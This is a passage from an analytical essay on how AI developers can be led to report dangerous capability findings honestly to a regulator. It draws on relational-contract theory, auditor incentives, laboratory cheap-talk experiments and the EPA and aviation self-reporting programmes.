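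The agreement can survive if the parties have planned for this. Her leeway shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so with k = 100 she will still accept a response of 2.68 to the gravest finding, which is stricter than the joint-best 2.33 but milder than the 3 she prefers. If she had instead promised the joint-best response in every case, she would break her promise over the most important model.

In Case B, the reports themselves become less informative as k rises. With the same effective discount factor, exact reports and joint-best responses remain possible until k reaches about 15. Beyond that, the developer would be expected to start pooling the most serious findings, and once k exceeds about 78, to tell the overseer nothing. The overseer would therefore learn least from the agreement about the models that matter most.

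High stakes also increase what a developer must give up to be believed when it reports a harmless model. In Case A, if k is 100, the developer must give up 58 instead of 0.58. A company that could easily afford the usual payments may be unable to afford one this large.

### A finding that ends the relationship

A finding might be so serious that the company closes or moves abroad. The effect on the overseer's promise depends on whether her response causes the closure or move.

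If the company will close regardless of what the official does, the prospect of its future reports gives her no reason to keep her word. If closure is only a risk, it may not matter much. In Case A with an effective discount factor of 0.93, the future is worth 3.8 to the pair, so even a 90% risk of closure leaves 0.38, more than her temptation of 0.167. But if the stakes are also ten times as high as usual, she will break her word once the risk exceeds about 56%.

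If the company would leave only if the official responded too strictly, she would end the relationship by breaking her promise of restraint. The risk of losing the company therefore gives her a reason to keep that promise, but it also lets the company threaten to leave during other disputes.

The developer may also have to give up more for its reports to stay honest. Suppose reports above 0.9 end the relationship, and the developer expects to gain 0.1 per period from continuing it. At an effective discount factor of 0.93, continuing is worth about 1.35. Every report of 0.9 or below must then leave the developer 1.35 worse off than it otherwise would, or a developer with a finding above 0.9 would understate it to keep the relationship going.

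### Capabilities that carry over

The calculations so far assume that each finding is independent of the last, but if a model can help someone make a pathogen, its successor probably can too. A developer that reports the capability today therefore also tells the overseer much about its later models, and it may face stricter terms for years.

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a principal who sees how well an agent performs in one period and then revises the terms for the next. A capable agent has a reason to hold back, because good performance brings tougher terms. As Malcomson notes, the model assumes that the principal cannot commit to future terms, so it fits regulators who may be unable to bind themselves or their successors.

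Malcomson found that informal agreements have a similar problem even when the principal cannot dictate terms. In his model, only the worker knows how burdensome he finds effort, and this never changes. A more productive worker can pretend to be less productive and get an easier job in every future period. To get him to reveal his productivity, the employer must offer him something better, but a slightly less productive worker could accept the same offer, collect the next fixed wage, do no work and quit. Extra money cannot separate the two workers because they value it equally, so only a distinctly harder task at the start can separate them.

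When productivity can take any value in a range, effort cannot make such a jump between every two neighbouring types of worker, so some types must stay pooled. Malcomson's proof assumes that the agreement cannot secure the most efficient effort from every type, and that the parties get as much as they can from the relationship once they know a worker's type.

*Grouping Agents with Persistent Types* (Malcomson, 2021) calculates how finely such an agreement can sort workers. If the cost of effort is quadratic, the agreement can sort them into at most two groups, and only if the discount factor is as low as two-thirds. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost that rises less steeply, the maximum is usually about six groups. A patient worker cares more about the easier jobs he would give up by revealing himself, so patience can make information coarser, the opposite of its effect in Kolotilin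 and Li's model.

These results do not apply directly to a developer, because Malcomson's worker both has the information and does the work. A variation on Case A shows what changes when the overseer makes the decision. Suppose the finding never changes and the developer can pay.

One exact report now determines the responses to all later models, so the developer has more to gain from lying, and honest reporting requires it to give up more. With an effective discount factor of 0.93, the total it gives up over time must be about 8.5 higher if it reports a harmless model than if it reports the gravest finding. With fresh findings, the difference was 0.58. Spreading the payments over many periods may not work, because the developer has less reason to keep paying once the overseer believes its report.

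The developer also loses its main threat, silence, because an overseer who already knows the finding has nothing more to learn. The developer can still pay her in each period for showing restraint. These payments can secure the joint-best responses if δ is at least 0.43 in Case A and 0.20 in Case B. The Case B threshold is lower than the 0.48 required with fresh findings because the developer values restraint highly there.

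But a version of Malcomson's problem returns if the agreement leaves the developer only just willing to keep paying. A developer that understates its finding values restraint less than one that really has the milder finding. It could therefore report falsely, receive a mild response for a while and then stop paying. To prevent this, the agreement must let the developer keep some of the gain from restraint, which requires a slightly higher δ.

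If only the overseer can give rewards, she has no reason to give them or show restraint after receiving an exact report, no matter how patient she is. The most the developer could do is reveal its finding in stages, so that she always has something left to learn.

Real capabilities lie between these extremes. Malcomson also considers types that usually stay the same but occasionally change at random. If a developer's next finding is the same as the last with probability 0.8 and is otherwise drawn again at random, the difference in payments falls from 8.5 to about 2.3. Honest reporting would be harder to achieve if capabilities only accumulated, because a developer that admitted to a dangerous one could not expect its next model to be safer.

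Some of Kolotilin and Li's results therefore depend heavily on fresh findings. Fresh findings make the future value the same after every report, so the condition for the overseer can compare her temptation with that single value. They also allow one unchanging agreement to be best in every period, and the proof that patience shrinks the pooled category relies on them. The result for δ = 0 does not need them, because it concerns a single period. The comparison of slopes does not need them either, provided the overseer's leeway is known and a report affects only today's decision.

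### Paying with milder decisions

If neither side can make payments, the overseer can still reward honesty through her decisions. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a long-lived principal who receives advice from a series of agents, each of whom deals with her only once. She wants good advice from later agents, so she can credibly promise to act partly in the current agent's interests. When they disagree only slightly, her best policy is usually to let the agent choose freely up to some limit.

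In the first example, the developer wants a response 0.05 milder than the overseer does and can send only three different reports. If the overseer promises to give the developer the response it wants, but never one below 0.05, the developer can report honestly. The average squared distance between the actual response and the one the overseer wants then falls from 0.0159 to 0.0023.

She would gain only 0.0025 on the same scale by breaking this promise, and she would then be back to the three vague reports. She will keep her word if δ is at least about 0.16. Turnover among developers does no harm, provided that new ones can find out how she treated the others.

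This works because the two sides nearly agree. They disagree much more in the main running example, where the developer never wants a response above 1/3 and the overseer wants 1.5 on average. There, letting the developer choose would hurt the overseer more than its information would help her, so she would do better to respond to every model with 1.5.

As Kolotilin and Li point out, patience therefore helps the overseer obtain information here, whereas with payments it only restrains how she uses it.

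### When the parties can forgive a breach

A threat of permanent silence is hard to believe if both sides would rather forgive a breach. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both sides would want to swap for another situation possible under the same agreement.

The theorem of Kivinen and Kuzmics on what an overseer can obtain from such agreements without payments makes two main assumptions:

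- The overseer has a single best response to each finding, and no two findings have the same one.
- For some range of findings that can actually occur, the developer would prefer one of her other best responses to the one she would choose.

The overseer's ideal is to learn every finding and respond as she likes. Under these assumptions, every renegotiation-proof agreement falls short of that ideal by a fixed amount, which greater patience cannot eliminate.

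This is because the overseer must be willing to punish a lie. She must do at least as well while punishing the developer as she normally does, or both sides would prefer to forgive the lie. If she normally gets almost her ideal payoff, she must also get almost that payoff during the punishment. But then she must still believe the developer's reports and respond to them nearly as she likes, so the developer can gain by lying again.

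The shortfall may be modest. Kivinen and Kuzmics consider the case in which every finding is equally likely, the disagreement is constant and the overseer's loss is the squared distance from her preferred response. Even if the disagreement is enormous, very patient parties can reach an agreement in which her average loss is only about 0.017, compared with 0.083 if she had no information. She achieves this by moving her response about 0.13 towards what the developer wants.

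For a gap of 0.05, their method gives a concession of about 0.017, roughly a third of the gap. However, agreements this good require the overseer to learn the true finding after each decision, so that she can punish lies. If she never learns it, the theorem's upper limit still holds, but she may be unable to get anywhere near that limit.

The running example satisfies both assumptions. They do not both hold when the overseer can only allow or stop a model, because many different findings lead her to the same decision. The same is true when a legal ceiling limits her preferred responses. Kivinen and Kuzmics give an example in which the theorem fails because the decision maker can punish the expert without making herself worse off.

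The theorem assumes that there are no payments, so allowing them offers a way around it. As described earlier, the offender can pay a penalty instead of facing permanent silence. Renegotiation then threatens the agreement only if the offender refuses to pay.

A ban on payments from developers need not prevent such a penalty, because the overseer would pay the developer if she visibly broke her promise. If the law or her budget also prevents her from paying, she must again compromise on her decisions.

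## What do outside evidence and the public interest change?

So far the overseer has known only what the developer told her. She could also run her own tests, hear from the company's employees or learn from an accident. Proposition 10 in Kolotilin and Li's 2019 working paper implies that if such evidence reaches her before she decides, it generally cannot help her and the developer as a pair, and may harm them.

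### Evidence that arrives before the decision

Kolotilin and Li add a public signal about the finding at the start of each period. They prove that the two sides can reach any payoffs with a less informative signal that they could reach with a more informative one. A more informative signal therefore cannot raise the best joint payoff, and can lower it for two reasons.

Outside evidence can weaken the agreement in two ways. A vague report cannot restrain an overseer who already knows the details, and punishments become milder. The developer's silence hurts the overseer less if she can learn about the model from other sources, and the developer no longer has to pay to avoid the presumption that its model is dangerous. Both sides then lose less when the agreement breaks down, so the agreement can sustain less restraint.

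The proof assumes that the signal is not random and that each result covers an unbroken range of findings. It also assumes that, in the harshest punishment of the developer, more serious findings never lead to milder responses. The running example meets this condition, as does any case where δ = 0 or the signal reveals everything.

The table shows the effect in Case A if a breach ends cooperation permanently. It lists the payments that support exact reports and joint-best responses.

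| Public evidence | Joint payoff after a breach | δ required | Developer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Shows whether the finding is above 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Shows the exact finding | 0.833 | 0.69 | 0 |

Even a rough test more than halves what the developer must pay, but it also makes the overseer's promise harder to keep. If the developer and overseer are patient enough to meet the higher patience threshold, their joint payoff does not fall.

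The effect of public evidence is less clear-cut in Case B. An overseer who knows every finding and does as she likes leaves the pair worse off than an ignorant one, so public evidence makes a breakdown worse for the pair. If the only threat is to end cooperation, exact evidence lowers the δ required for joint-best responses from 0.48 to 0.43. Under the harsher threats in Proposition 10, which hold each side to its own worst outcome, exact evidence raises the required δ from about 0.06 to 0.11. Impatient pairs lose under either kind of threat, because they can no longer pool.

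Kolotilin and Li conclude that the party with the information and the party making the decision should remain independent of each other. If the stakes are equal, letting the informed party decide also lowers the best joint payoff. They acknowledge that unequal stakes complicate this conclusion. In Case B, a developer that set its own restrictions would gain at most 0.17 by abandoning the joint-best response, a third of the overseer's maximum gain from doing so.

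### Evidence that arrives afterwards

Kolotilin and Li assume that the overseer never learns the finding, but the case for pooling depends only on what she knows when she decides. It should therefore still hold if the finding comes to light at the end of the period, after she has acted on the vague report.

An accident investigation or a delayed audit could therefore check a developer's honesty without undoing the restraint. If a developer said "above 0.65" about a finding of 0.9, the investigation would confirm that it told the truth. But this works only if each decision concerns a new finding. If the next model has the same capability, evidence that arrived too late for the first decision will be available before the second.

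### When payments cannot secure honesty

Proposition 10 assumes that the developer can make its reports credible by offering money or favours. Evidence then adds no useful information in the model, because the developer and overseer could already achieve exact reporting with no loss to the two of them combined. If bribery law or a lack of suitable favours rules this out, the alternative to evidence is either no information or rewards that the overseer can barely provide.

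In Case A, rewarding honest reports leaves the overseer only 0.031 per period better off than ignoring the reports. Tests that revealed the finding before she decided would be worth 0.281 to her, even if she would never deal with the developer again. Testing would be better for her than rewards if it cost less than 0.25 per period. It would also raise the joint payoff by 0.21, before subtracting the cost of testing.

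Later discovery can also make reports honest. Suppose the overseer in Case A takes reports at face value and gives the joint-best response. A developer with the gravest finding then does best by reporting one-seventh of it, which raises its payoff by 0.5. If the truth emerges one time in ten, a fine of 5 for understating removes that gain and the smaller gains from every milder finding. An honest developer never pays the fine, and a court can enforce it because the evidence now exists. The overseer still has to promise restraint, which requires a δ of about 0.42, as with the statutory fee.

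Employees may be the most likely source of such evidence. A law can reward them for coming forward and allow private prosecutions as well as government ones. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) write in *Tripartism* that England relied heavily on private prosecutions in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. When the U.S. Congress revived the idea under the False Claims Act, many cases followed, mostly against defence contractors suspected of defrauding the Treasury. Those cases concerned fraud, so they are only indirect evidence about safety reports.

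A whistleblower could also weaken an honest agreement. If an employee told the overseer the exact finding before the overseer made her decision, a category meant to restrain the overseer would no longer do so. Protecting only disclosures made after the decision would avoid this, but it would also silence an employee who knew the developer's report was false while there was still time to act.

### Rules that rest on test results

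An overseer with usable evidence may not need an informal agreement. Under the entry-fee licences that Singh and colleagues propose, the regulator does not have to promise restraint or value the future, because each licence fixes in advance what each test result is worth to the provider.

Their main theorem identifies which requirements such a scheme can enforce perfectly, keeping out every non-compliant provider and no compliant one. The set of results that count as non-compliant must be closed, meaning roughly that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

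Checklists often fail this test. Suppose a model must refuse more than 60% of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity. One system refuses 90% in biology and 40% in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 65% in both fields and passes, though it has improved neither system. The regulator can prevent this by forbidding all such mixtures, but then it will also exclude some providers that met the standard properly. It could instead set a threshold for a weighted average of the two scores, which would treat both systems and the mixture alike.

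Singh and colleagues tested their licences on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. One classifier relied largely on the background, which the rule was meant to prevent. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum payout of 250, the better classifier's licence reached the maximum as results accumulated, while the other's never recovered the fee. This small demonstration tested a well-understood fault, but a regulator of advanced AI would first have to know which faults to test for.

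A licence therefore works for a danger that the regulator can define and measure, even imprecisely. It does nothing about a capability that only the developer has thought to look for, so voluntary reporting is more useful there. A licence of this kind also shows only whether a system complies, but an overseer choosing among many responses needs to know how severe a finding is.

### Whose payoff does the agreement maximise?

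The theory defines the best agreement as the one that is best for the developer and the overseer. In a footnote to their 2019 working paper, Kolotilin and Li acknowledge that their lobbyist and politician "collude, which hurts public welfare". The politician in that example wants what the public wants, so the public does best when the lobbyist reveals everything and she follows her own preference. Payments can achieve this even if δ = 0, whereas the restraint that a longer relationship makes possible harms the public.

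The running example shows how large the harm can be. The table measures the public's loss in Case B as half the squared distance between the overseer's response and the one the public wants. This measure leaves out payments, which might compensate the public a little if they went to the treasury.

| Arrangement in Case B | Public's loss if it wants 3θ, like the overseer | Public's loss if it wants θ |
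|---|---|---|
| Exact reports, no restraint | 0 | 0.667 |
| No informative reports | 0.375 | 0.542 |
| Exact reports, restraint with a leeway of 1.6 | 0.597 | 0.005 |
| Findings above 0.65 pooled, same restraint | 0.649 | 0.002 |

If the overseer speaks for the public, the agreement leaves the public worse off than if the developer had told her nothing. Without information, she imposes a response of 1.5 on the most dangerous models, but after the pooled report she imposes only 0.87. The agreement does much less damage in Case A, because the joint-best response stays close to what she wants. The public's loss there is 0.074, compared with 0.375 without information.

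The last column reverses the ranking. An overseer may be stricter than the public would like, for example because people blame her for an accident but not for a useful medical model that never reached them. If the public wants the joint-best response, the pair's agreement serves the public almost perfectly. The theory does not settle which column is closer to the truth. For catastrophic capabilities, though, the people at risk far outnumber the two parties to the agreement, and there is little reason to expect the joint payoff to include all their losses.

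### What a vague report withholds from everyone else

A pooled report of grave findings is defensible because the overseer learns from it that the model is dangerous, and pooling may keep her from banning the model when tighter access controls would make it safe enough. If she would otherwise overreact, pooling benefits the public as well as the developer.

In the model, the information only helps one overseer choose one response. Real findings have other uses. Health officials preparing for an engineered outbreak would need to know whether an AI system can guide a novice or only help a trained biologist. Another developer with a similar system would want to know which tests exposed the problem. A report that gives only "above 0.65" would not help either of them much, and the joint payoff does not include the harm caused by what they don't know.

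The developer might give the details to emergency planners and the vague report to the overseer. This would preserve her restraint only if the planners kept the details from her, which is strange to ask of two parts of the same government. Publishing the details after her decision would be easier to defend, and it would not undo her restraint when findings are fresh. A short delay may be tolerable for a danger that takes months to prepare for. It is much less tolerable when other developers are about to release models with the same capability, and findings are also least likely to be fresh in those cases.

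The case for pooling is therefore stronger when a finding matters only to the decision about one product than when others must act on it.

### Capture, and the case for admitting a third party

Collusion of this kind is close to what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to *Tripartism*, the conditions that help a regulator and a company learn to cooperate also encourage capture and corruption. Rotating officials and limiting their discretion make capture harder but also inhibit cooperation. A relational contract between a developer and an overseer has the same problem, since it needs officials who stay in their posts.

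Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured agency as one that gives some weight to the company's payoff. Greater weight makes the agency less tempted to punish a cooperating company, but also less willing to retaliate against one that doesn't cooperate. Some capture can therefore be desirable. In the running example, an overseer who counted the developer's payoff as fully as her own would always want the joint-best response and would need no future reward to choose it. Whether this would be good for the public again depends on whose preferences the public shares.

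Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation, which they argue can prevent harmful capture while leaving room for the beneficial kind. The group does not need to watch everything. *Tripartism* describes an Australian consumer federation that had the resources to sit on only about fifty standards committees at a time. For some of the others, it asked to see drafts and minutes. It also trusted the standards body to warn it of trouble, because the body knew that the federation would probably find out anyway and make a political fuss.

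An AI safety group could have a similar role without destroying a pooled agreement. It could see the reporting categories, the payments and the overseer's decisions, and object if a category was too broad, but it would not see the exact finding before the overseer decided. Insurers might also want to take part, since *Tripartism* notes that they have pushed for tough standards elsewhere to limit their own losses.

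This remedy is open to doubt. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. A safety group may need to please its donors, or may want publicity more than a good agreement. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves call their case purely theoretical and ask others to find out where it holds.

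### Paying auditors to look

A government that relies on private auditors for evidence must also give them a reason to be thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models auditors who choose between thorough and superficial work when the government cannot tell the difference. Thorough work costs an auditor 1 unit more than superficial work. AI companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to develop their systems safely.

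Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in this model. Companies facing a thorough auditor behave safely, so she catches nobody and loses the money she spent on better methods. Auditors learn to do superficial work, and companies then learn that they can be unsafe. Bounties may also tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor a fixed amount and taking it back if she missed unsafe behaviour that later comes to light. A thorough auditor deters such behaviour and so keeps the money. If superficial audits detect nothing, any payment above 1 makes thorough work worthwhile. In simulations with a payment of 1.2, many auditors were thorough where it mattered most, though some became less thorough once companies were behaving well.

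In the model, the government always discovers what a negligent auditor missed. If it discovered only one failure in ten, a superficial auditor would keep her payment nine times out of ten, and the payment would have to exceed 10. The scheme therefore still relies on the government to verify auditors' work. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to be able to monitor AI companies well themselves. They still prefer auditors to direct regulation when nobody knows how large the risks are. In their model, a government regulator with the same detection rate deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down where the risks are too low to justify the delay.

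Auditors can also have ties to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in a company they audit, and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold. It also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer.

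These safeguards would also rule out most of the ways a developer could reward a private auditor for believing its reports. Extra consulting work or the prospect of a job would be a convincing voluntary transfer, but it would compromise the auditor for the same reason. An auditor who followed the safeguards would have to rely on her own tests, or on fees and penalties paid to someone else.

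## What do experiments and other regulated industries show?

The theory predicts that payments can make an unverifiable report believable, and that an overseer who would overreact should be told of the gravest findings only as a group, without distinctions among them. The closest tests are laboratory games in which people advise each other for money. Regulators that reward companies for reporting their own violations offer a looser comparison.

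### Repeated advice in the laboratory

In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2020), an experiment by Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson, an adviser learns whether an investment is good or bad and makes a recommendation. A receiver then invests fully, partly or not at all. The adviser earns 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and nothing otherwise, so he always wants the receiver to think the investment is good. She wants to invest fully only if it is. An adviser with a bad investment is much like a developer with a dangerous model, and full investment corresponds to the mildest response.

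Each pair plays repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.75. In theory, the adviser will be honest if the receiver still invests partly after bad news, although she would prefer not to invest at all. Vespa and Wilson call this concession an information rent. If either player breaks the arrangement, she invests partly from then on, whatever he says. Lying about a bad investment gains him 2/3 at once, but he then loses the extra 1/3 per round that honesty would have earned him, which is worth 1 after discounting (1/3 × 0.75/0.25). If she gave him nothing for bad news, he would lie, because he would gain 1 at once and lose only 0.5 in later rounds.

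The detailed results are in the *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019). Each version of the experiment ran in three sessions of 14 or 16 people, with about 460 relationships in total. The table covers the last eight of each person's twenty relationships, after everyone had time to learn the game.

| Version | Advisers honest about bad investments | Receivers invest fully in good ones |
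|---|---|---|
| Repeated play only | 26% | 28% |
| Receiver also sees what the adviser would have said in the other case | 32% | 35% |
| Receiver can pay the adviser | 57% | 52% |
| Pair can chat before they start | 80% | 86% |

Repetition alone did not make advisers significantly more honest overall than in a version that gave them a new partner every round. This surprised the experimenters, because people in one-off games of this kind usually reveal more than theory predicts. Letting receivers see an adviser's whole plan, including what he would have said in the other case, did not help significantly either.

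The players' difficulty was agreeing on how to share the gains. Two research assistants read 180 of the conversations in the chat version and agreed in 175 cases about whether the pair had mentioned the information rent. The pair had mentioned it in 77% of those 175 cases. Only about 7% of pairs mentioned an arrangement that gave the receiver all the gains. Players threatened a specific punishment in only 7% of the conversations about the information rent. When a pair mentioned the rent, the receiver was 51 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good investment. People who explain a bargain well may also be better at keeping it, which could account for some of this difference.

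Voluntary payments from the receiver also made advisers more honest. Receivers paid advisers instead of making softer decisions: after bad news, 87% refused to invest, compared with 56% when they could not pay. The effect on investment is less certain. When Wilson and Vespa compared only session averages, payments clearly raised honesty but did not clearly raise investment in good opportunities above its level with repetition alone.

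This experiment comes closest to testing rewards from an overseer, though its conditions were easier than those an overseer would face. The receiver learned the truth after every round, so she could catch a lie and punish it. Even so, advisers with bad news lied 43% of the time when the receiver could pay them. Advisers could not make payments themselves, so the experiment does not test Kolotilin and Li's method for making a reassuring report believable.

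The chat results suggest that a developer and an overseer should openly discuss the reward for honestly reporting a dangerous capability. An overseer who waits for the developer to infer the reward from her past decisions may never get an honest report. But bribery law could make this discussion awkward if the overseer is a public official.

### Backing words with money

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested whether people burn money to be believed. They recruited 220 students in Amsterdam and had most of them play 45 rounds with changing partners. A sender saw a number between 0 and 10, sent a message and could burn up to 100 points. A receiver then picked a number between 0 and 10. She wanted her pick to match the sender's number, while the sender wanted it to be 1, 2 or 4 higher, depending on the version of the experiment. A high sender's number therefore corresponds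 to a safe model, which a developer would like to claim to have.

In theory, senders can reveal every number exactly by burning points equal to twice the gap times the number. With a gap of 4, a sender who saw a 10 would have to burn 80 points, although a perfect decision was worth only 60 to him. If senders can use only words, theory predicts that they will send one of two vague messages when the gap is 1 or 2, and convey no information when it is 4.

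The players relied mostly on words. Senders exaggerated and receivers discounted the messages, but the messages conveyed more information than the theory of cheap talk allows when the gap was 1, and probably when it was 2. Receivers followed the messages less closely as the gap grew. In the last 20 rounds, the correlation between message and decision was 0.94 with a gap of 1, 0.82 with a gap of 2 and 0.45 with a gap of 4.

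Senders burned money mainly when their number was above about 7.5, where they had little room left to exaggerate. They did so more often when the gap was larger, but burned far less than exact reporting requires. Even so, senders who burned more exaggerated less, and receivers trusted them more. Burning money raised senders' earnings only if they had high numbers.

The theory therefore predicts the direction correctly, since the people with the most reassuring news paid to be believed. It predicts the amounts less well. A schedule like the one in Case A works only if developers pay almost exactly what it prescribes, and these players did not come close to the theoretical schedule even after 25 rounds of practice. The experiment also did not test payments that the receiver keeps, which senders might be more or less willing to make than to burn money.

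A model by Kartik, in which people dislike lying, explained the players' behaviour best. The estimated dislike fell from 0.23 with a gap of 1 to about 0.15 with the larger gaps. A similar dislike in companies might help AI oversight, but it would be weakest where the overseer needed it most. A company's report also passes through lawyers and managers who did not run the tests, so I would expect companies to be less reluctant to lie than the students were.

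Other experiments also find partial honesty. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, suspected that people exaggerate because most experiments only let them send numbers. When he let them write freely, they still exaggerated and still revealed more than theory predicts. In *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, players could buy unverifiable reports about an object for sale at auction. Those selling reports who wanted the object themselves often told the truth, even though this tended to raise its price. Many who did not want it lied or sent useless messages, and by the last rounds players had almost stopped buying reports.

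### Why these experiments do not test pooling

None of these experiments tests the prediction about grave findings. The investments in Vespa and Wilson's experiment are either good or bad, so pooling them would leave the receiver with no information. In de Haan and colleagues' game, the disagreement is the same for every number, so pooling could not help the pair.

A proper test would need fixed pairs, many possible findings, senders who can pay, and highly responsive receivers. The receivers should learn the finding only after they decide, if at all.

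The experimenters would also have to choose the discount factor carefully. In Case B with δ = 0.37, pooling gains the pair only about 2% of what it could earn, and few players would notice. With δ = 0.26, the gain is about 15%. Even then, players might settle on exact reports because those are easier to understand. The chat results suggest letting players talk first, since a pair that struggles to agree on a simple reward is unlikely to find the right cutoff without talking.

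### Companies that report their own pollution violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company has 21 days to report a violation after discovering it. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit, it can avoid all of the part of the fine based on the violation's gravity; otherwise, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The company also gets a loose assurance that the agency will not recommend prosecution. According to EPA (2021), more than 10,000 organisations had reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities by 2020.

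These penalty reductions are in writing, so unlike a relational contract, they do not depend on goodwill. A company that reports a violation may also hope for fewer inspections, but that reward does depend on goodwill, because the EPA has never promised it. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, quote the agency's position that inspections remain at its discretion, although it may treat a company that audits itself as a lower priority. Inspectors disagreed about what a report meant. One told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, and another that he would be more suspicious, because a company that makes one mistake is probably making others.

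*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a later version of the same work, examined what inspectors did. The researchers matched 688 facilities that had reported violations with others in the same industry that had not. The facilities in each matched group had the same number of inspections and violations, and the same record of enforcement actions, in each of the two previous years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. The researchers then tracked Clean Air Act inspections and accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks and spills, for up to five years.

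| Facilities that reported a violation | Change in inspections | Change in accidental releases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Recent violations or enforcement actions | No detectable change | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |

The inspection result is good evidence that officials will give a reward that nobody has promised. However, they rewarded companies whose clean records they already knew, and a report alone did not earn much. Facilities with poor records also reported violations, so the burdens of reporting did not by themselves separate these facilities from those with clean records. Toffel and Short had argued that these burdens should make a report a convincing signal, because reporting requires an internal audit system and may attract the regulator's attention.

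It is harder to tell whether the companies really improved. The 2007 draft found that they had better compliance records after reporting, but inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations, and may overlook some as a favour. Data on accidental releases do not depend on inspectors, but companies report their own releases to the EPA, so a company could improve its figures by reporting less. Matching also cannot rule out that a new manager both reported the old violation and repaired the tanks. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published article, concludes that both compliance and environmental performance improved and that the companies had deserved the lighter scrutiny. This seems the most likely reading, but it rests on observational data.

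It is also unclear whether the prospect of a reward leads companies to report violations. Short and Toffel found in other work that companies were more likely to report after an inspection or a prosecution, which suggests that they feared being caught. But Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had reported violations with 551 that had not and found no evidence that inspections made reporting more likely.

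Companies mostly report minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical reported violation concerned paperwork rather than emissions. It also discusses reasons the policy may be unattractive for larger violations: the penalty reduction does not cover what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the EPA's intentions about criminal prosecution are uncertain. The pattern has lasted. According to the National Law Review, about 55% of reported violations fall under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which mainly requires companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they hold or release.

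This is partly because EPA (2000) excludes repeat violations, violations that cause actual harm and those that may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment". The studies above therefore show how companies and inspectors behave when violations are fairly minor.

The reward's value also changes with the government. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, describe a December 2025 internal memorandum in which the EPA told its staff to put quick compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement in both current and new cases. Companies that come forward gain less from leniency if the agency becomes more lenient towards everyone.

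### Aviation's safety reports

Aviation has a much older programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in 1975. Pilots and others send reports to NASA instead of the FAA, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

This arrangement deals with the recipient's temptation by keeping the report from the official who might act on it. That works when the purpose is to learn about hazards across a whole industry. But an AI overseer needs the report to decide how strictly to restrict the model it describes, so keeping the report from her would remove its main benefit.

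The programme's long life is also only limited evidence that it works. Toffel and Short cite government auditors who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of its effectiveness. Pilots' willingness to report shows that they trust the protection, but not how much they leave out.

### What carries over to capabilities that nobody else can test

The cases differ from the theory in ways that matter for AI.

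| Setting | Can the recipient check later? | Is the reward in writing? | Are the gravest matters excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolotilin and Li's model | Never | No | No |
| Repeated-advice experiment | After every round | No | No |
| EPA penalty reductions | Often, by inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer EPA inspections | Often, by inspection | No | Yes, in the cases studied |
| Aviation reports | Sometimes | Yes | Accidents and crimes |

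Whether an overseer can check what companies report probably matters most. EPA inspectors gave their unwritten reward to companies with clean records, which they knew from inspecting the companies themselves. An overseer who cannot test for a capability has no such record. She may know that a developer has reported dangerous findings before, but not whether it reported all of them. I therefore expect her to reward the wrong developers more often than the EPA rewarded the wrong companies.

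Under these programmes, a company that reports no violations also pays no fee, and the EPA does not assume the worst of it. The overseer in Kolotilin and Li's theory would assume the worst, so neither programme tests this part of the theory. The only evidence for it here is that some senders in Amsterdam burned a little money when they had good news.

Excluding the gravest findings from rewards would do particular damage if the overseer could not check reports. Suppose that in Case A only the overseer pays, and she gives the usual rewards for findings up to 0.8 but none above. A developer with the gravest finding gets −0.49 if it reports honestly. If it reports 0.8 instead, it faces milder restrictions and collects a reward of 0.37, so its payoff rises to 0.09. Every developer with a finding above 0.8 would make the same false report. The EPA's exclusion is less of a problem because serious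 pollution often comes to light anyway, and a company that hid it would face the full penalty.

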